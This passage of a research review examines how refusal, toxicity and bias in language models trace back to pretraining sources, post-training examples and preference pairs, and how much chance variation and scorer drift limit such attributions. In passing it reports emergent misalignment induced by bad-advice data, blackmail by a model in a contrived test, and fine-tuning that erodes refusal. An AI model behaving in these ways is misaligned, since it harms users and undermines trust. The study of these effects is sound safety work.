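With the second judge, the recipe's share falls to 23% and the pretraining run matters most. There is no good reason to prefer WildGuard's figure, since in an earlier round of hand labelling the second judge was correct in about 60% of the cases where the two disagreed. Chang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the recipe matters more than the run for harmful prompts.

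The evidence for chance is clearer for harmless requests. The run explains 72% of the variance in how often models answer them, and its interval doesn't overlap with the recipe's. In one recipe, four models built on the first base model answered 57% to 64% of the harmless prompts, while four built on the second answered 69% to 74%. All eight had the same pretraining data and post-training examples. A developer who trained only one of these base models could easily blame the data for an overcautious assistant.

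### Removing sources from Dolma

Five of the 25 recipes directly test the effect of removing domains while keeping the number of training tokens fixed. One uses the full Dolma 1.7 corpus. The other four each leave out Reddit, code, both maths and code, or Flan (a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers).

Chang and colleagues don't discuss these removals separately, but they publish the average rate for every recipe. Each average covers six models (three pretraining runs with two post-training seeds each) and has a standard error of about 1.79 points. The difference between two such averages has a larger error:

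√(1.79² + 1.79²) ≈ 2.5 points.

The last column of the table shows each change divided by this error. A ratio of about 2 is the usual minimum for ruling out chance.

| Removed from Dolma | Non-refusal rate, by the judge | Rate after correction | Change in the judge's rate | Change / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.5% | 28.7% | – | – |
| Reddit | 53.8% | 28.4% | −0.7 points | 0.3 |
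| Flan | 50.8% | 26.7% | −3.7 points | 1.5 |
| Code | 53.6% | 28.2% | −0.9 points | 0.4 |
| Maths and code | 51.9% | 27.3% | −2.6 points | 1.0 |

None of the changes reaches twice its standard error. Even the largest, from removing Flan, would appear by chance in about one comparison in seven, and there are four comparisons. Correcting for the judge's mistakes roughly halves both the changes and their standard errors, so it makes none of the changes more convincing.

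The direction of the Flan result is plausible. Flan consists of instructions followed by answers, so it could teach a base model to always answer instructions, and removing it could make later refusal training more effective. On the present evidence, removing Flan could have lowered the non-refusal rate by almost 9 points or raised it by about 1, so the effect would be worth testing with more pretraining runs.

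The Reddit result makes it unlikely that Dolma's heavily filtered Reddit posts are a major cause of refusals or of their absence. The posts could still have some effect, because a 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +4 points, which includes effects larger than the typical difference between recipes.

### Which requests a model refuses

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests, so Chang and colleagues compared every pair of models prompt by prompt. They correlated the two models' non-refusal rates, adjusting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. They also took the prompts that one model answered at least nine times in ten and counted how many the other model answered that often too.

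| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that both answer reliably |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop in correlation comes with a new pretraining run, even when the data stays the same. Changing the data as well lowers the correlation by only another 0.03. The same order held within all 25 recipes. In a smaller hand-labelled test, models that shared a base model also agreed more than models from different runs, so the gap is not just an artefact of the judge.

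Pretraining data does influence *which* requests a model refuses, but much less than chance differences between runs do. Chang and colleagues could always identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from using only its non-refusal rates. When the model came from an unfamiliar run, they identified its recipe in only 24 of 50 cases, though guessing would have been right in about two.

Part of this difference between runs comes from the internal refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues described. Chang and colleagues took pairs of models from different runs on the same data. For each prompt, they set the strength of the refusal signal in one model to its strength in the other. Models from separate runs agree less than models with the same base, and this change closed about half of that gap. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, agreement got worse. Identical post-training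 thus seems to produce a refusal signal in every model, but how strongly a given request triggers it depends partly on chance variation in pretraining. The test covered 12 pairings of models from a single recipe.

The comparison holds only when post-training stays the same. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models with the same base model but different safety examples had a correlation of only 0.558. Changing the safety data affected which prompts a model refused more than changing the pretraining run did, and changing the recipe had the smallest effect of the three.

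### Adding text about harm

Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text much more than the Dolma removals did. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained a series of models with 1.7 billion parameters. One model trained on ordinary text, and another only on pages that scored 0. For later versions, they added explanatory rewrites of pages that scored 1 to 3, then refusal dialogues made from the worst pages, and then articles that present the reasons for refusing as moral lessons. In the last version, they also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text to label it as potentially unsafe.

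All the models then went through instruction training that included examples of refusal. Immediately afterwards, they all refused nearly every harmful request in standard tests, whatever their pretraining data. They differed only after further fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems, a step known to weaken refusal. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
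|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmful text labelled | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the result 5 points worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model trained without unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' results with 4chan, but the evidence is weak because Maini and colleagues seem to have trained only one model on each corpus. If their models varied as much as Chang and colleagues' did, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points, roughly the size of the reported rise. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and models.

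The overall improvement is far too large for that explanation. Compliance fell from 43.8% with filtering alone to 20.0% with all three kinds of added text, and each addition lowered it further. The size of any single step is less certain. For example, Maini and colleagues present moral lessons as the most effective addition, but the fall of about 5 points after adding them is no larger than the rise from filtering.

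The labels are a special case because they also changed post-training. Maini and colleagues added the same marker to a tenth of the safety examples they took from one dataset for instruction training, so that the model would continue to recognise it. When they used the marker only in instruction training, with ordinary pretraining, the model still complied about 30% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore depended on labelling the pretraining text. It's less clear whether a filter could achieve anything similar, since labelling requires the harmful text to stay in the corpus.

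These results are mainly about how well refusal survives later training, and less about whether a model learns to refuse. But the base models already differed. When Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts for a base model to complete, the model trained on ordinary text produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with all the safety changes. Instruction training hid this difference, and fine-tuning on harmless data partly brought it back. Chang and colleagues cite a similar case from Lu and colleagues (2026), who varied only the last 1% of the tokens in a pretraining run. The resulting models refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning but differently after the full post-training. An experiment that tests refusal at only one stage could therefore miss an effect of the pretraining data.

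A model that refuses more harmful requests might also refuse more harmless ones. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Their paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals, but the results section reports no such loss.

A follow-up, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), found a less orderly pattern. It tested the released models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with GPT-5 as the judge. Among the unmodified models, the one trained on the safest pages and rewritten harmful pages refused the most harmful prompts, ahead of the versions with added refusal dialogues or labels. All the models refused few harmless prompts. The ranking doesn't contradict Maini and colleagues' table, because these models had not gone through the extra fine-tuning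 on maths. It's also imprecise. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points from the choice of prompts, and variation between pretraining runs would add to that.

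## Can refusal be traced to sources of post-training data?

Researchers have traced refusal to post-training examples more successfully than most other assistant behaviors. Changing the pretraining recipe usually shifts refusal rates by only a few percentage points, but in two open models, removing selected post-training examples had a clear effect on refusal.

The experiments below use training data attribution, which here means ranking individual examples by how much each seems to contribute to a behaviour, then removing the highest-ranked ones and retraining. Removing whole datasets is a poor way to study post-training because the data for supervised fine-tuning or preference training usually mixes coding, maths, ordinary conversation and safety, and a model trained without it would be much less useful.

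### Removing examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

OLMo 3 is a family of models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter version that had not yet gone through supervised fine-tuning. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, Rosser and Lee used only 1% of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

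They picked seven behaviours that fine-tuning seemed to strengthen:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had a language model score the answers. They then ranked all the training examples in several ways. A second language model read each example and judged its likely effect. A linear probe scored the model's internal activity on the example. Influence functions estimated the example's effect from gradients. A fourth method compared how fine-tuning had changed the model's activity on the example and on questions that bring out the behaviour. They removed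 the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top 10% of examples worked no better than random removal, and removing 25% did little more. Removal seemed to work with the probe for ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed, since the model's scores on all the other behaviours were also like those of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The result for feelings is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings". Removing 10% should have been more than enough, yet the model reassured users just as often. Deleting the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

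Refusal fell when Rosser and Lee removed the examples ranked highest for it, and rankings from the probe and the language-model judge worked best. They also trained adapters on only coding problems or only reasoning and science problems. Refusal did not increase at all in these adapters, but the other behaviours still appeared, although bold text and reassurance were weaker. When they combined the coding data with the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned and was stronger than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%.

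Together, these tests are better evidence than removal alone, because the model refused less without the selected examples and adding them to data that did not teach refusal restored it. But 25% of the sample is over 6,000 examples, and the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. A much smaller set might be enough. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which also uses refusal as its test case, cites earlier evidence that even small amounts of safety data can change refusal substantially.

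### A test with a known culprit

The weak results for the other behaviours could mean that the ranking methods don't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, and 18.72% of answers to eight general questions were misaligned. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

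| How they chose the examples | Finance examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Change in internal activity | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Whole finance source | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

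Most of the methods can therefore find a narrow cause when there is one. Removing the whole finance source is the best possible choice here because it contains nothing worth keeping, and the judge came close to removing all of it without seeing the source labels. Influence functions are the exception, since their 1.8-point advantage over random removal could be due to chance. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, even before counting variation between training runs.

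Influence functions also removed more finance examples than the method based on changes in activity, but left twice as much misalignment. This suggests that some finance examples matter more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on OLMo 3 with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After training on all of them, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, but removing the 20% with the most estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average of 12 runs, so the differences are much less likely to be due to chance than those from a single run.

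Influence functions were more useful here than in the finance test. One reason may be that Paulo and colleagues compared each example's influence on bad and good answers to the same question. This cancels out features common to both answers, as IF-Guide does for toxicity. They also found that the most influential examples differed between models, so removing examples based on another model's ranking would probably have a smaller effect.

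### Ranking examples by a concept

When researchers use influence functions to explain a particular answer, the top-ranked examples often share that answer's topic or wording rather than the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence calculation but replace the probability of an answer with

*f*(*x*) = **v** · **a**(*x*).

Here **a**(*x*) is the model's internal activity on a test prompt *x*, and **v** is the direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil". An example ranks high if training on it is expected to push the model's activity further along **v**.

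The researchers also derive two shortcuts by leaving out the correction for curvature and then the gradients. One measures how far an example's answer lies along **v** compared with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = **v** · [**a**(training answer) − **a**(model's own answer)].

The subtraction matters because the model learns little from an example if it would already answer that way. The faster version drops the second term and works as a simple probe. For 1,000 examples, it took 57 seconds, compared with 142 for the version with subtraction and 1,161 for influence functions.

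Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four. The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. But the simple probe sometimes failed completely when the misaligned half consisted of maths solutions with mistakes, because an incorrect calculation doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

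They then used the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simple probe ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since harmfulness generally rose with the amount of data. The experiment didn't measure refusal separately.

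### Taught or only brought out?

Most of the ranking methods can find a narrow cause when one exists, so Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the behaviours they studied don't have one in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model may already have learned to imitate several kinds of assistant, each with its own set of habits. Training on almost any assistant-like examples, even coding problems, would then bring out the whole set. They distinguish these behaviours from ones that fine-tuning teaches, such as refusal.

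Several results support this account. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens, which include instructions and worked reasoning. Some of this data comes from Tulu 3, an earlier post-training collection that Ai2 also reused in the fine-tuning data. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model and matched it on some behaviours, but its refusal rate did not rise. They also took answers from the published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours without further prompting, but it did not refuse or tell users that their feelings are valid.

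The second exception is a problem for the account. If fine-tuning teaches the model to validate feelings, removing the relevant examples should have reduced this behaviour, but it didn't. Many examples, including some that never mention feelings, may each contribute a little to the behaviour. Rosser and Lee list this as an alternative explanation and can't rule it out.

They also repeated some tests on a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, which they had to fine-tune four times as long before it acted as an assistant. Removing selected examples worked somewhat better on this model, particularly for feelings at the 10% level. This fits their explanation, since the model should have had fewer assistant habits to begin with. But the effect was still smaller than they expected, so mid-training is probably not the whole explanation.

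The experiment's small scale also limits what it can show. Only 49% of the adapter-trained model's answers passed a test of whether they were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. A model that often strays from the question may score low on a behaviour it still has. Full fine-tuning also uses about a hundred times as much data and could teach habits that a small adapter only brings out.

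### Removing an example or changing its answer

Removing an example also doesn't teach the model a different behaviour in its place. The model may still learn the original behaviour from milder examples, or fall back on what it learned earlier. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) separates the effect of removing examples from that of replacing their answers. In one experiment, the team trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model learned to doubt that the year was really 2026 when a newer Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly didn't when trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other models.

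The doubt disappeared when the team used the original answers for only the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and kept Gemini's answers for the rest. Removing those prompts instead had almost no effect. The team saw a similar pattern with 540 role-play prompts and the model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Removal experiments alone would not have shown that these prompts mattered.

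Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for refusal in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen refusal in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model. They then deleted those examples or rewrote their answers, and did the same to random examples. By default, they changed 2.5% of the data. The table shows safety scores on two sets of harmful requests (higher is safer).

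| Change to the fine-tuning data | Jailbreaks | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Selected examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Random examples deleted | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Selected answers rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Random answers rewritten to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Selected answers rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Random answers rewritten to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 |

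Deleting the selected examples reduced refusal no more than deleting random ones. Rosser and Lee found that refusal can be removed, but they deleted 10% or 25% of their data and got their best results with probes and a judge instead of influence functions. If a model learns refusal from thousands of examples, deleting a small share should make little difference because the model can still learn it from the rest.

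Rewriting had much larger effects, but they are weaker evidence of where refusal came from. Rewriting *random* answers to comply lowered the jailbreak score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones, and lowered the HarmBench score about half as much. Much of the change must therefore come from the new answers, regardless of what the model had learned from the old ones. Rewriting the selected answers as refusals also worsened the model's score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

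### Preference data that weakened refusal in OLMo 2

The clearest case of tracing a change in refusal comes from preference training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, examines a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody planted. The 7-billion-parameter model refused a certain kind of harmful request after supervised fine-tuning, but often complied after preference training. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

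The preference data contains about 378,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. To find the responsible pairs, the researchers took 150 requests that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. They calculated the average change in internal activity,

**b** = average of [**a**(answer after preference training) − **a**(answer before)],

and scored each training pair by the cosine between **b** and **a**(preferred answer) − **a**(rejected answer). A pair gets a high score if the difference between its two answers resembles the change in the model's behaviour. The researchers computed all the activity with the model as it was before preference training.

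In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude, sexual or otherwise questionable request and the rejected answer refused it. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, so the dataset trained models both to comply with such requests and to refuse them. To build the dataset, a varying selection from 20 language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best-graded answer became the preferred one. The top-ranked pairs may have got in because a grader that rewards following instructions could easily prefer a compliant answer to a refusal.

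Goodfire then changed the data, repeated preference training and tested each new model on 120 requests from real conversations, with 100 answers to each.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models | 84% |

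The 30,000 pairs make up about 8% of the dataset. Removing them didn't noticeably reduce the model's ability in maths or following instructions, although needless refusals rose slightly. Swapping the answers worked better than removing the pairs, probably because each pair then trained the model to refuse, but it also slightly lowered the maths score. At 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking gave better results than a language-model judge or a gradient-based method, but both did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with about $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

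Removing four of the 20 models is a form of source removal, and it reduced harmful answers the most. However, it probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, the share of pairs with at least one answer from the four would be

1 − (16/20 × 15/19) ≈ 37%,

or over four times as many pairs as the probe removed. The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different set, and the 84% seems to be the result for the best set. Source removal was effective here, but ranking individual pairs probably achieved most of the same reduction with much less loss of data.

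### Dolci and Tulu 3

A later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in newer preference data. It trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all but the largest on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs, and the largest model was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data instead. Preference training improved each model's general ability but made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals, which developers often want.

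Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict such changes before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Their predictions closely matched the actual changes across groups of features (*R*² = 0.9). The researchers linked the loss of refusals to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. Ai2 (2026) describes this as tracing part of the loss, and says it was possible because the individual pairs and intermediate models are public.

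A developer could avoid weakening refusal by skipping preference training, but would also give up the gain in general ability. Tracing the problem to particular preference pairs lets the developer keep the rest of the dataset. This is the main advantage over removing whole sources, which can show that a dataset weakens refusal but not which part is responsible.

Removing the pairs was not the best remedy, however. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with reward shaping, which keeps the data but changes the reward that the model learns from:

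new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted behaviour in the answer).

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning a behaviour from the removed pairs, but reward shaping with a large enough λ can train the model towards the opposite behaviour. Reversing the sign can also make reward shaping strengthen a wanted behaviour.

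Behaviours confined to a narrow subject were harder to correct. Training on Dolci also made a model more likely to invent links when users asked for help on sensitive subjects, to flatter people who had nonsensical ideas about physics and to write an odd kind of fan fiction. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After the researchers filtered out the fan-fiction pairs, preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before preference training.

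## How far can an attribution to a source be trusted?

Most attributions to a single source are tentative, because the missing source is rarely the only difference between two models. Random variation in training, the scoring tool and the text that replaces the source can all change a measured behaviour. A source can also look harmless only because another source contains the same material, and an effect found in a small base model may disappear in a large assistant.

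### Luck in training

Bias scores can vary a lot between training runs on identical data, even when accuracy hardly changes. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia text, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained five small classifiers on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured the correlation between the classifiers' preference for "he" or "she" in 60 occupations and the real proportion of men and women in those jobs, where zero means that the preferences don't follow the proportions at all.

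Every model had about the same accuracy on the pronoun task (62.6% ± 1.2%), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaged over each model's five classifiers, the correlation was 0.45 ± 0.11. If the pretraining run had made no difference, the spread of these averages would have been only ± 0.05, so about four fifths of their variance came from pretraining.

This makes comparing two single models almost useless for this measure. The difference between two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.16, so an experimenter who trained one model with a source and one without it could easily see a drop of that size even if the source had no effect.

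Gender-bias scores for individual professions also vary between pretraining runs. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions, and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The ratios from different runs had a correlation of only about 0.60, so one run's scores explain about 36% of the variation in another's.

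The ratios also kept changing late in training. In the second half of RoBERTa's pretraining, after its prediction error had levelled off, the standard deviation of a profession's ratio was between 21% and 95% of its mean. The result can therefore also depend on when researchers stop training. Tang and Jiang warn that this undermines attempts to find a corpus's biases by training an existing model on it a little longer, as Choenni and colleagues did with news outlets.

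The best evidence on models trained on the Pile is in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each with different random seeds. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, but on two multiple-choice tests, models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bias scores varied widely, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small, unreliable tests more than real differences in bias.

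This is consistent with the BERT results. A model's score on a fixed list of 60 occupations may be a stable property of that model, even though a different list would rank the same models differently. In both cases, a difference in score between two models is weak evidence that one is more biased in general.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training error. If 4% of runs go wrong like this, a set of ten models has a 34% chance of including at least one. Such a run should be visible in the training logs, so researchers should check them before attributing an unusual result to the missing source.

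Longpre and colleagues attribute any systematic difference between their fine-tuned models to pretraining. But a pretraining run's outcome depends on chance as well as on the data, and they pretrained only one model per corpus, so they cannot separate the effects of chance from those of the data.

### How many models a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of independently trained models needed for each of two corpora:

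*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation across models trained on the same corpus, and Δ is the true difference between the corpora. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, σ was 3.44 points. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes

2 × 2.80² × (3.44 / 3)² ≈ 21 models per recipe,

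or 42 in total. The number falls quickly for larger differences.

| True difference | Models per recipe |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 47 |
| 3 points | 21 |
| 5 points | 8 |
| 8 points | 3 |
| 14 points | 1 |

The last two rows are optimistic because the formula assumes that researchers know σ, and one or three runs are too few to estimate it well. The models must also come from separate pretraining runs, because two assistants built on the same base model share any chance effects from its pretraining.

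This calculation isn't possible for toxic generation in the Pile experiment, because training only one model per corpus gives no estimate of σ. If σ were also 3.44 points there, the changes of 2 to 4 points on non-toxic prompts would be far too small for one run to confirm.

Comparing models in pairs can reduce the number needed. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, then compared it with its earlier version. The bias correlation fell by 0.16 on average (p = 0.001), although the scores before and after overlapped. If the scores within each pair had a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 3-point difference in the refusal example would take five pairs instead of 21 models per recipe.

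Chang and colleagues retrained a base model and found that using the same random seed for both corpora is not enough to create such pairs. Training two branches from one partly trained model does create a pair, as in Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment. But the shared model may already have trained on the source, so the comparison measures only the source's effect late in training.

Training more models doesn't make up for having few test items. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, and their average bias correlation was 0.06 lower than that of the models given only some extra training. The difference looked convincing when the researchers allowed only for variation between models (p = 0.005). But a different set of 60 occupations could have given a different result, and allowing for both kinds of variation raised the p-value to 0.13. Their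 method repeatedly redraws models and test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. Researchers could use it for source removals whenever they have several models per corpus.

A study of nine domains also makes nine comparisons. If no domain mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Dividing the 5% threshold by nine keeps that chance below 5%, but the 3-point example then needs 35 models per recipe instead of 21. Extra runs on the full corpus help most, because every comparison uses them.

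### Scoring tools that change

Even with enough models, the measured change may come from changes in the scorer. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old text with Perspective and compared the new scores with the published ones. About 25,000 sentences in *RealToxicityPrompts* originally scored 0.75 or more, but by February 2023 only 5,228 did.

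Such changes can reverse a comparison. HELM is a public benchmark whose developers scored the toxicity of 37 models' output as they added each model. Rescoring the same output changed the results of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of a detoxification method published months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The method's developers had taken their baseline results from an older paper, so part of the reported improvement could have come from the newer scorer. The drop of about 10 points from rescoring is larger than the effect of any single domain on non-toxic prompts in the Pile experiment.

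Within one study, researchers should save all generated text, score it all at the same time and record the date. They should rescore the prompts too, because the division into toxic and non-toxic prompts also depends on the scorer. Models looked less toxic when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations than when they rescored both.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old output with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least measure how closely a replacement agrees with it. A replacement that researchers can download and keep would avoid scoring that changes without notice.

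### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Longpre and colleagues used it for both. When the same tool is used for both, the evaluation may miss the same kinds of toxic text that the filter missed.

Suppose 8% of a model's output is toxic, half of it openly abusive and half subtly hostile, and the scorer detects only open abuse. A filter based on that scorer cuts open abuse from 4% to 1% of output and leaves subtle hostility at 4%. Toxicity measured with the same scorer would fall by 75%, but actual toxicity would fall only from 8% to 5%, or by 38%.

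Coalson and colleagues' Detoxify filter reduced toxicity in a billion-parameter model by 40% as measured by Detoxify, but by 27% as measured by a second classifier. A word-list filter, which doesn't depend on either classifier, reduced it by 24% and 19% respectively. The gap is wider for the Detoxify filter, as we would expect if using the same classifier to filter and to test exaggerates the filter's effect. But the second classifier is designed to detect implicit toxicity, so the two classifiers also measure somewhat different things.

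Toxicity scores can also overstate how much of the text a filter removed was toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's developers normalised its scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for that set. In a collection of web pages where only 4% are toxic, a page scoring 0.5 would then have a 4% chance of being toxic, and a page scoring 0.9 a 27% chance.

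This fits the results on C4. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the documents, while Mendu and colleagues labelled only 2% to 4% of web pages as toxic. By their standard, most of what the stricter filters removed was probably harmless, and losing it may have caused some of the damage to other abilities.

Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective had an undocumented limit and scored only the first 501 characters of each input. Unless researchers split a novel into pieces, its score depends only on its opening lines. In that case, the high toxicity scores for books would have to be interpreted differently, because a long book would have no more chance of scoring high than a short comment.

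Removing a whole source avoids the circularity, because no scorer chooses the text to remove. But the scorer used on the models' output may still make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's. For example, a model trained without novels may write less dialogue, and Perspective could misjudge dialogue more often than plain description because it was trained on forum comments. The best check is to have people label a random sample of output from each group of models without knowing which corpus the models were trained on.

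Bias tests need the same care. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, borrow from psychological testing the questions of whether a measure gives consistent results and whether it measures what researchers intend. One widely used test of word embeddings is sensitive to how often words occur in the corpus, and can give contradictory results for word lists with similar meanings. Removing a source changes word frequencies, so it could change the score on this test without changing how the embeddings represent men and women. An attribution is more convincing if it holds for several word lists and more than one test.

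### Sources that contain the same material

Removing one source at a time can miss a cause that two sources share. Suppose a corpus contains two forums, A and B, and researchers train a model on each combination. The invented figures below show the percentage of prompts that produce toxic text. In the first case, both forums contain the same insults. In the second, one forum supplies the insults, the other supplies the arguments in which people use them, and a model needs both.

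| | Same material | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forum | 10% | 10% |
| Only A | 30% | 10% |
| Only B | 30% | 10% |
| Both forums | 32% | 32% |
| Effect of A, by removing it from the full corpus | 2 points | 22 points |
| Effect of B, by removing it from the full corpus | 2 points | 22 points |
| Effect of both together | 22 points | 22 points |

In the first case, the two separate effects add up to 4 points, although the forums together account for 22. In the second, they add up to 44, which counts the same effect twice.

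Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoid both problems. They average a source's effect over every order in which researchers could add the sources:

value of *j* = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ B(S and *j*) − B(S) ].

The sum runs over all sets S of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in the set, *n* is the total number of sources and B is the measured behaviour. With two forums there are only two orders. If the forums contain the same material, adding A first raises toxicity by 20 points and adding it second raises it by 2, so

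value of A = (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points.

Forum B also gets 11 points, and the two values add up to the full 22.

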